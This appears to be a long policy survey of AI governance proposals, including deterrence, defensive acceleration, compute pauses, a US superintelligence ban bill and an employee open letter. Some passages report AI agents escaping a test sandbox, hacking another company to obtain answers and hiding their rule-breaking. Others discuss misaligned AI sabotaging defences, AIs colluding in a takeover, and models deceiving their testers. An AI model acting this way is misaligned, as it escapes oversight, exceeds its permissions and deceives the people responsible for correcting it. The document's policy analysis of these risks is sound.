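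The US also has to believe China's threat. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" and followed them with little action, so American leaders might think it was bluffing. He suggests that people who favour MAIM pursue the strange-sounding policy of making China more worried about American AI.

### Expose the data centres or protect them?

Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM leads to a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the US races to superintelligence. He values the slowdown at the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future shared with China. He values the race at the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future dominated by the US.

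Suppose the chance of aligning superintelligence is 60% with a slowdown under MAIM and 30% in a race, and that a future shared among countries is worth 80% as much as one the United States controls. The slowdown then scores 0.48 and the race 0.30. If nuclear war counts as zero, MAIM is the better choice as long as its risk of causing one is below 37.5%. But if alignment is easy enough that a race also has a 60% chance of success, the race scores 0.60 and is better even if MAIM carries no risk of war. Someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely would have to support MAIM for other reasons, such as a strong preference for a world that no single country controls.

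A government that wants MAIM should put its data centres in remote places and leave them open to attack, while one that wants to race should fortify its data centres, prepare to train across scattered sites, and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney recommends research on verification in either case, because it would keep an agreement possible.

Mazarr doesn't want a race to dominance, but he would still protect the data centres. He proposes that the US and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the US disperse and harden its own so that a first strike would fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), the latter a former co-author of Mazarr's, make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would make the AI industry more resilient so that the US could deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. The RAND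 researchers expect panic if the data centres are left exposed, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect a heavily fortified race to cause it.

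## Building defences instead: d/acc and adaptation

Mazarr would protect data centres so that nobody gains by attacking them. Vitalik Buterin wants similar protection for almost everything an attacker might target, including software, the air inside buildings and the information people rely on. He first described the policy in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a response to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto praising technology and markets. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm and thinks delaying progress by even a decade would do enormous harm. But he makes an exception for AI, which he thinks could cause human extinction, and he wants people to choose deliberately which technologies to speed up.

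### d/acc

The "d" in d/acc can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin thinks these go together because people can manage with much less central power when defence is easy. When attack is easy, they need a powerful protector, who may then abuse the position. His example is Switzerland, where mountains have helped the country survive while its cantons keep a great deal of power. He complains of "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme power in the hope that it will use that power wisely.

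Buterin wants to defend against pandemics with better air filters, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, wastewater monitoring for new viruses, and vaccines that local laboratories could make within a month of an outbreak. He wants to protect people from hackers with secure operating systems and phone chips that stay safe even if the rest of the phone is compromised. He also wants tools for judging disputed information, such as Community Notes, which adds a correction to a social media post when users from across the political spectrum approve of it. He expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, so he wants communities to be able to survive without long-distance trade.

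Most of the defensive work in d/acc would be worth doing even if AI turned out to be harmless, but a halt would then be a very serious mistake. People who are unsure about the danger should therefore find d/acc easier to support than a halt.

Buterin's dislike of central power also leads him to object to MAGIC, which he thinks could easily become a world government. In nine polls across several platforms, he asked his followers whether they would prefer that one group monopolise advanced AI or that everyone be delayed by ten years. He varied the group from poll to poll, and a majority chose the delay every time. His followers are not a random sample, but the results made him wonder whether an outright ban on very advanced AI might be more popular than licensing a few developers.

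He also doubts the opposite approach, in which many companies build superintelligence and none gets far ahead. Ethereum's developers reduced the share of its network that depended on one program from over 70% to under 45%, but only through constant deliberate effort. With AI that improves itself, the leader might pull away too quickly for anyone to restore the balance. In 2023, his preferred long-term answer was for people to merge with AI, starting with brain-computer interfaces, because he expected that somebody would eventually build superintelligence unless a world government policed every small group that had a few chips.

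### Why access controls wear out

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general case for preparing society. It distinguishes between changing what AI can do or who can use it, through measures such as safety training and export controls, and adaptation, which means reducing the harm from AI that people can already use.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a defence company's staff into revealing passwords. The company could make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, so that fewer people attempt the attack. It could train staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open the most sensitive files, so that fewer attacks succeed. It could also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that bought the stolen files could not trust them. Bernardi and colleagues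 call these measures avoidance, defence and remedy, and none of them requires control over the AI.

The argument for adaptation is that such control gets harder every year. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost OpenAI at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 at least 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule that kept a fixed capability from people who would misuse it would eventually have to cover individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues think would be impractical and undesirable. They still want controls on AI alongside adaptation, and recommend releasing new models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

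Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the same trend to argue against the nonproliferation plan of Hendrycks and colleagues. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025), she separates policies aimed at the most advanced models, whatever those are at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Policies for the most advanced models can concentrate on a few huge computing clusters, while policies for a fixed capability must deal with ever smaller ones. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

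Someone who accepts this reasoning assumes that many actors will get dangerous capabilities whatever governments do. MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent that. If it worked for decades, adaptation would still be useful but much less urgent.

The case for adaptation also relies on most of those actors being harmless. When a hacking tool becomes public, a few criminals get it, but so do millions of companies that want to protect themselves. That is a big advantage if they can use the tool to fix their own systems. Having a harmless majority helps much less against an epidemic, because a single hostile group could start one and everyone else's good intentions would not stop it.

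### How long is the buffer?

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments and companies know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might help power companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment, or check who is ordering synthetic DNA. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also give defenders more time, because they can start preparing earlier. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

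*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's economic effects will arrive slowly because organisations take years to change how they work. It recommends resilience as the main defence against misuse. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations. They also argue against nonproliferation on the grounds that, within a few months at most, the public gets access to roughly what the leading models can do. If restrictions gain only that much time, they say, the urgent task is to prepare for what comes after.

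But a short gap is bad for adaptation too. Suppose hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable equipment, and a new hacking capability becomes public six months after it first appears. To be ready in time, the hospitals would have to start 18 months before any model had the capability. Either someone must forecast it, which MIRI thinks nobody can do reliably, or the hospitals must prepare without knowing exactly what is coming.

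Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, and many of their measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. Getting the measures carried out is harder. A restriction on AI companies may need only an order from the president, whereas resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among agencies, schools, hospitals and power companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this and has done little so far. They would rather improve how the government normally works than give it emergency powers over what companies can publish. That might well be better for democracy, but it makes their plan depend on a reform that could take longer than the buffer lasts.

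Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. She would be pessimistic if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and a risk of losing control of superintelligence. Even a single threat might arrive too soon, for example if a new technique suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She doesn't offer adaptation as an answer to AI takeover, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

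### Technologies that favour attack

In MIRI's reply, Scher and colleagues argue that some weapons are cheap to use and very hard to stop, with biological weapons a possible example. They add that an effective defence can still come too late. It may be possible to secure all critical software eventually, but AI systems will probably be able to attack it before other AI systems finish securing it. Superintelligence might also make entirely new kinds of attack possible, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

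The "at least one" is important because defenders who were very likely to cope with any single technology could still fail against one of many. If AI led to 20 dangerous technologies and defenders had an independent 95% chance of coping with each, they would have only a 36% chance of coping with all 20.

But a halt has a similar weakness. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each year, its chance of lasting 20 years would also be 36%. Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle for this sort of reason. One breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared. Resilience spreads protection across several defences. To attack with a pathogen, a terrorist has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn skills that are hard to pick up from written instructions, and governments can make each step more difficult.

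Buterin tries to quantify the defence against pandemics in his July 2025 response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the essay with his objections in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant tests that prompt infected people to stay at home by a factor of three, and even crude ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to a factor of 18, though he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles from spreading.

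Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would bring that to one or below, so outbreaks would die out, but a factor of 10 would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, and the disease would keep spreading. The estimate also assumes that the filters and tests are nearly everywhere and that people who test positive stay at home. Someone designing a pathogen could try to make it spread better than measles, or choose one that doesn't travel through the air. Still, the calculation is a good reason to doubt that biological attack will always have the advantage. Even if the defences only slowed an epidemic, they would give people more time to develop a vaccine.

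MIRI's point about unknown technologies is harder to answer, since nobody can build a specific defence against a weapon that hasn't been thought of yet. Stockpiles, backup power and other general precautions would help against some surprises. For the rest, defenders have to hope that AI will invent countermeasures as quickly as it invents weapons.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the field where people have the most experience of automated attack and defence. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and issuing fixes faster. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone can download many of these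 programs, but they have become mainly defensive tools. Defenders can use them more effectively than attackers because they have better access to their own systems.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers had the upper hand for a while during this change, and they think AI could give attackers the advantage again. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at particular risk, because many of their systems are poorly defended. Kapoor and Narayanan want experts to use AI to test those organisations' networks, and they want rewards for finding flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

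The older flaw-finding programs are only a partial precedent, because a person usually still had to turn the flaw into an attack. Bernardi and colleagues warn that language models could speed up both finding flaws and exploiting them, which would help small groups such as terrorists attack critical infrastructure.

Defenders could still stay ahead if they got the best models first. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using the most advanced systems to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker, widely available systems. This would be one way to use Toner's buffer, but repairing flaws is likely to take longer than finding them, particularly for a hospital that can't switch off its computers.

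Buterin expects the defence to win eventually, because developers will be able to find every important flaw before they release a program. He supports this with a graph of falling error rates in software, but the graph comes from an AI-generated survey and assumes that programmers use the best available techniques, so it isn't strong evidence about ordinary software. He also accepts that attackers would find many flaws if they alone had a superintelligent tool for finding them, so he and MIRI both expect a dangerous period followed by a safer one. They disagree about whether society can get through the dangerous period.

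### Defending against a superintelligence

AI 2027 gives its leading AI almost unlimited powers. Buterin's main objection is that the scenario leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are today, even though it includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, he says, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters in people's buildings. And if a vast number of superintelligent AIs can't write secure software, perhaps superintelligence isn't as powerful as the scenario suggests.

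The defences don't have to be perfect, he argues, because an AI that already had a powerful position in the world might not risk it on an attack with a substantial chance of failing. But local authorities must control their own physical security, the hostile AI must be unable to hack all of their defences at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. To meet the last condition, he would give people AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Someone targeted by a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a slightly less intelligent AI.

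Kokotajlo asks who would build that analyst. In his scenario, the leading company wrongly believes it has solved alignment, and its AI helps it buy, merge with or outcompete its rivals. By the time anyone could build a trustworthy analyst, the misaligned AI could sabotage the effort. It could also fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop it. Kokotajlo thinks defenders probably couldn't overcome a six-month lead. He would be less worried if several companies were within three months of each other, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

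Tom Davidson, the researcher who raised the "dry tinder" objection to Plan A, is more hopeful. He argues that even a superintelligence would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover, so defenders six months behind might still have time. He adds that employees could ask human experts for the 50 best defensive projects and check whether the AI's list left out anything important. Kokotajlo replies that outsiders already disagree about whether AI companies are doing enough to prevent a concentration of power, and that employees would find it just as hard to agree that their AI was holding back.

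They also disagree about what several misaligned AIs would do. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thinks they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson replies that any one of them could instead make a deal with humans and report the others. If Finnveden is right, having many developers offers little protection when they use similar methods and make the same mistakes. Buterin's defence works only if at least one AI near the front is on the human side. This is a much stronger assumption than the assumption that most people are not terrorists, and the defenders have no direct evidence for it.

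Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people would prepare even if they could. When some users developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of their delusions. The example concerns a small market and a problem few people had expected, so it is weak evidence about whether people would prepare to defend a power grid. But d/acc requires someone to pay for protection before the first disaster, and governments have often waited until afterwards.

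### Buterin's compute pause

After Buterin's first essay on d/acc, critics told him that the approach would be fine if the world had half a century, but that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three years after that. In his January 2025 essay, republished as *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), he considers what he would do if they were right. He would start with legal liability, mainly for people who use AI harmfully but also for the companies that develop or supply it. He would even consider making the owner of a hacked device liable if an AI used it to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone a reason to improve their security.

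If that wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. AI chips for industrial use would contain a small secure component that let them keep running only if they received new authorisation every week. Three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, would all have to sign it.

The same signatures would authorise every chip, so nobody could keep one country's data centres running while shutting down the rest. This is meant to address Buterin's worry that governments will exempt their own armed forces. He would leave consumer devices alone and accept that some computing power would fall outside the controls, so that no one had to put a kill switch in every laptop or coerce small countries. The switch would also do little harm to developers until someone used it.

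Using Buterin's switch would be a halt, in some ways harsher than the one MIRI proposes. MIRI would let people keep running existing models, whereas the switch would turn off the chips that run them as well as those that train new ones. Both plans need worldwide cooperation between governments and reliable control over chips. The main differences are that Buterin would wait for signs of danger, limit the pause to a year or two, and use the time to build defences. He thinks a year of wartime effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

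Delay would make the switch less effective, because it works only on chips that contain it. If governments required it in all new AI chips and the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would take a little over three years before the switch could remove 90% of the computing power, and more than six years before it could remove 99%. In the five-year emergency that Buterin has in mind, governments would have to begin almost immediately, well before the signs of danger that are supposed to justify a pause. They could go faster by finding and modifying existing chips, but then they would need much of the tracking system that MIRI proposes.

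The pause would also become less effective as algorithms improved. A 90% cut would leave a tenth of the computing power, but two years of threefold annual progress would make the remaining chips nine times as useful. Progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for their experiments, but the pause doesn't restrict research. At the start of 2026, even a 99% cut would have left about 150,000 H100-equivalents, and a government could have hoarded many of them in advance.

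By July 2025 Buterin no longer saw slowing AI down as only a last resort. In his response to AI 2027, he writes that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He thinks the least intrusive way to slow dangerous progress is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and notes that the secure chips needed for cyber defence would also help countries verify compliance.

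## Acting in one country first: a US ban and "Pacing the Frontier"

Buterin's hardware treaty, like most of these plans, needs several governments to agree. A single government can act sooner by restricting its own companies, and the US is the obvious place to start because most of the leading developers are American. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a national ban on superintelligence. Two months earlier, employees of AI companies had made a much milder request to the US government, for the means to slow AI down later if necessary.

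An accident that July made both ideas seem more urgent. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to an assignment. The agents told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules and tried to hide it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

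### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. In their summary, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", or that could easily be modified to do so. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

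This standard is much lower than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because an AI only has to equal humans, and only across a broad range of tasks. The summary also doesn't specify which humans the AI must equal. The best models of late 2026 already outperform the average adult at mathematics, programming, translation and many other tasks, so a strict regulator could decide that superintelligence already exists.

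The Act would also ban systems that might be precursors to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, and a company could not use one internally.

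All other advanced development would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to send the department their plans before starting work and get its approval before releasing a model. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, roughly the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Its drafters would have to write their own definition of recursive self-improvement, because the full bill uses the term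 once without defining it.

### Recognising danger by its traits

The Act bans systems based on what they can do, regardless of how much compute went into them. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens every FLOP threshold but not these bans. If a developer found a way to train a banned system with a tenth of the chips, the system would still be illegal.

The disadvantage is that a regulator can count chips before training starts but can't test a model until it exists. If MIRI is right that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, a company may not find out that it has broken the law until it tests the trained model. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company whose last model came close to having a listed trait might therefore be afraid to train a bigger one, which is presumably what the sponsors want.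 But the prohibited system would already exist by the time anyone prosecuted the company for building it.

Tests can also miss things. The ability to deceive people is one of the listed traits, and a model that has it may be able to deceive its testers. A Google DeepMind researcher wrote in July that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. It is also discouraging that OpenAI took two weeks to notice its own agents, since a government department would probably know less about a company's systems than the company does.

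Reason objects that the traits are too common. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, they said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The Act lists both traits, so by the sponsors' own account it would outlaw models already in use. The deception trait might cover even more models, since any chatbot that can bluff in a card game can deceive a human. The department would have to decide whether that counts.

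That objection is serious if the aim is to leave existing products alone, but weaker if the danger has already arrived, as the sponsors seem to think. In their press release, they note that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, and complain that none has taken meaningful steps to do so. Still, the ban on possession would be remarkably strict. Someone who had downloaded a Chinese model with one of the traits would apparently be breaking the law by keeping it. Even MIRI's agreement would let people keep such a model.

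The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might spare some models from the ban. That could work for knowledge of pathogens, which a developer can leave out of the training data. Removing the ability to do AI research would be much harder, because a lot of that research is programming, and a model that writes ordinary software well can also write the software that trains models.

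The list works only if the traits appear well before superintelligence, in a form testers can detect, and are rare in systems people want to keep. Research automation probably meets the first condition better than the other traits do, because it is the route usually proposed for an intelligence explosion. It clearly fails the last condition, because AI companies now depend on it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, would accept a pause of several years and wants a federal AI agency. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The ban's permanence is easier to defend than its being unilateral, because a later Congress could repeal the Act if researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely.

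### What the employees asked for

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,224 signatures and later passed 1,300. Its signatories say that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down now.

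The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a first-day count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. These shares are small, but the staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who do no research.

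The signatories agree on little beyond the request. One OpenAI employee who signed opposes stopping and looks forward to a world with many superintelligences. Another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban in the near future. Both can support building a brake because the statement leaves open who would use it and when.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks this vagueness conceals the danger. He compares the statement's opening, which says a better future is "not guaranteed", to engineers saying that a bridge could greatly improve people's commutes when it might collapse. He also doubts that security measures or oversight would help once AI was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz prefers Soares's wording but thinks far fewer people would have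 signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. He is probably right, which makes the 1,300 signatures weaker evidence of support for a halt than they appear.

### Why the companies won't stop alone

Anthropic had explained its reasoning in a June report, "When AI builds itself". The company's typical engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, and AI wrote 80% of its code. Anthropic said that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that several leading companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Otherwise, whoever continued in secret could take the lead. OpenAI, endorsing the employees' statement in July, said that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it.

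Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing no matter what its rivals do, even though all of them would be better off if they all stopped. In that case, a promise to stop is worthless without inspections and penalties. But a company that believes the next system could kill its own staff has no reason to continue once its rivals have stopped. It only needs to be sure that they have, so inspections might be enough without penalties. Which case applies depends on how much each company fears misalignment, and the mixture of opinions among the signatories suggests that the companies differ.

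Companies also have an obvious interest in saying that they can't stop alone, and the claim isn't entirely true. Sam Altman said in a podcast that summer that OpenAI had already halted some of its work to deal with misalignment. A company can evidently pause briefly, at least right after an embarrassing failure of its own models. Mowshowitz would require any company that fails its safety tests to stop until it passes them, whatever its competitors are doing.

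A national law would solve much of the problem because it would stop every American company at once, so Anthropic would not have to worry that OpenAI was carrying on. The companies' argument is therefore a good one against voluntary pauses, but only the part about foreign competitors still works against the Act. Casar argues that no other industry is allowed to set its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk.

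### Will the tools be ready?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the employees' claims in August 2026. It reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, and that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, projects in a simple forecast that over 99% of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar time.

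Automation doesn't necessarily speed up progress, since experiments still need chips and data. In August IFP found the evidence mixed. Anthropic's tests showed its newest models above the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's help with research. This makes the employees' concern look more reasonable than it did in the summer, though well-specified tasks are also the easiest for AI.

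The request makes sense only if governments can build the tools before they need them. Anthropic notes that past arms control regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". Plan A's timeline is more optimistic, allowing a year or two for its monitoring equipment. On that timeline, if work had started on the day the statement appeared, the equipment would have been ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028, just before or during the period when the companies expect full automation. Unlike Plan A, the employees didn't ask for a halt to training in the meantime, so any delay would shorten the time left to use the tools.

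IFP suggests ways to develop verification faster. It wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have at least $84 million a year and to lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology. The consortium would build a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. Separately, intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor a foreign country's compute without that country's help. Most of this would cost little compared with training frontier models, and the data centre would be useful for testing almost any of the treaties described above.

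### Pacing without slowing down

The employees never defined "pacing". IFP's definition falls far short of a halt, and AI might still improve much faster under it than it does today. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing AI or safety research.

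This version does little harm if automated research turns out to be safe, because nobody would cross a threshold. IFP thinks having this plan ready could also stop politicians from responding to public fear with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would block useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

IFP's version assumes that dangerous research can be separated from the rest, and that there will be enough time to move resources after the danger becomes visible. Companies would also have to prefer the incentives to the research, and they might not if the research promises a decisive lead. Someone who shares Soares's view of self-improving AI would regard "much faster than today" as the problem. A moderate slowdown might be enough for someone mainly worried that new hacking tools will arrive faster than hospitals can repair their systems.

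### Slowing down only in the US

Sanders and Casar would pursue export controls and an international ban, but they would not delay their domestic pause for either. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after a US-only pause began. Creating a cabinet department and writing its first rules could easily take longer than that, so the US might lose its whole lead before any rules existed.

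Six months is the time needed to catch up, though, and a follower may find it harder to pull ahead. While behind, it can read the leader's papers, copy ideas that are known to work, and train its own models on the answers of better ones, a technique called distillation. IFP recommends that several federal agencies help companies prevent distillation. If the leader stops, the follower can still use everything the leader has already released, so it may catch up on schedule, but then it has nobody to copy. Suppose that half of China's progress comes from American work. A US pause would then delay the next advance beyond the frontier by much more than six months, because Chinese companies would have to make it at half their former speed and with far fewer chips.

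Nobody knows how much of Chinese AI progress depends on following US companies. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies do original research, and they might invest more in it if they had no one to follow. Export controls would help slow them, provided that smuggling didn't offset the controls. The dependence argument shows that a US-only pause could gain more than six months, but not that it would be safe to continue the pause for decades.

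Even a short delay could be valuable. One reader quoted by Mowshowitz used to think pausing was pointless, but now believes six months might decide the outcome because AI agents have made the best alignment researchers so much faster. The Act might well prevent this benefit, because an agent that greatly speeds up alignment research can probably speed up other AI research too, which would make it illegal under the Act.

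For someone who mainly fears misalignment, a US pause at least postpones the first dangerous system. If the main danger is American companies gaining too much power, as Sanders's attacks on "Big Tech oligarchs" suggest, a domestic law targets the right people. But anyone who mainly fears Chinese dominance will see the Act as surrender. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the US would keep its lead.

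IFP tries to satisfy both camps by recommending that the US extend its lead with stricter export controls and better security, and use the extra time to manage the risks. A larger lead would let American companies slow down for longer without being overtaken. But it could also convince China that the US was preparing to dominate it, which is the fear that prompts sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The plan works best if American leaders would use the lead to work on safety and can persuade China of that, and Trump's speech makes both harder.

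### Whether China would join

Anthropic's June report had drawn criticism on this point nearly two months before the employees' statement appeared. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) agrees with the warning but points out that the report never mentions China. He thinks a global pause can't be achieved without Beijing, and that Beijing is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American advantage.

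That motive may not be an obstacle, since it is part of why China accepts the deal in Plan A. But China would also gain from cheating, so the question is again whether inspectors could catch it. Anthropic admits that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

Goldstein also predicts that self-improving AI will shorten the time between innovations from months to seconds. If so, the response window would vanish and no agreement would help. Anthropic's report gives a reason to doubt this. The company expects the pace of such research to depend entirely on the supply of compute, and large training runs take days even at the biggest sites. But small changes to a model's software could come much faster, and inspectors might miss them.

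Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the statement, thinks an agreement could start with only the US and China. IFP would use the two governments' existing talks on AI to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification. This is more modest than the international effort the employees requested, and it may be more acceptable to a president who told the same United Nations audience that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

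## How much computing power a dangerous AI needs

MIRI's agreement, MAGIC and Miotti's draft treaty all set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, while Forethought would set it at 10²⁷. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so researchers can't check these numbers against one, but they can measure how much compute today's best models take and how quickly that amount is falling.

### What the best models take

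Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The figure includes pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, and the later rounds of training. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

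At the half speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under four months. All the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026 could have done it in under two hours.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0. He also cut his estimate for the Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000. A careful outsider had apparently been wrong by a factor of two about some of the most closely watched models in the world, so a government estimating a rival's secret run could easily do worse.

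A final training run is only a small part of what it takes to develop a model. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ run costs about a million dollars, so a 10²⁶ run would cost very roughly $100 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, though much of that presumably went on serving customers and on experiments. Someone who already knows the method has to pay only for the final run, while someone who has to discover it also pays for failed experiments. FLOP thresholds apply to the final run, but MAIM depends more on total compute, including experiments, because a project doing its own research is much bigger and easier to find than one that is copying.

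### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and attribute the rest to better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that extra inputs don't explain.

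The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023, the study estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, which is a factor of 2.83 a year and about 22,000 over the whole period. But the newer models were also bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of methods and size. One critic thinks that correcting for this could reduce the total about tenfold, and the annual rate to roughly twofold.

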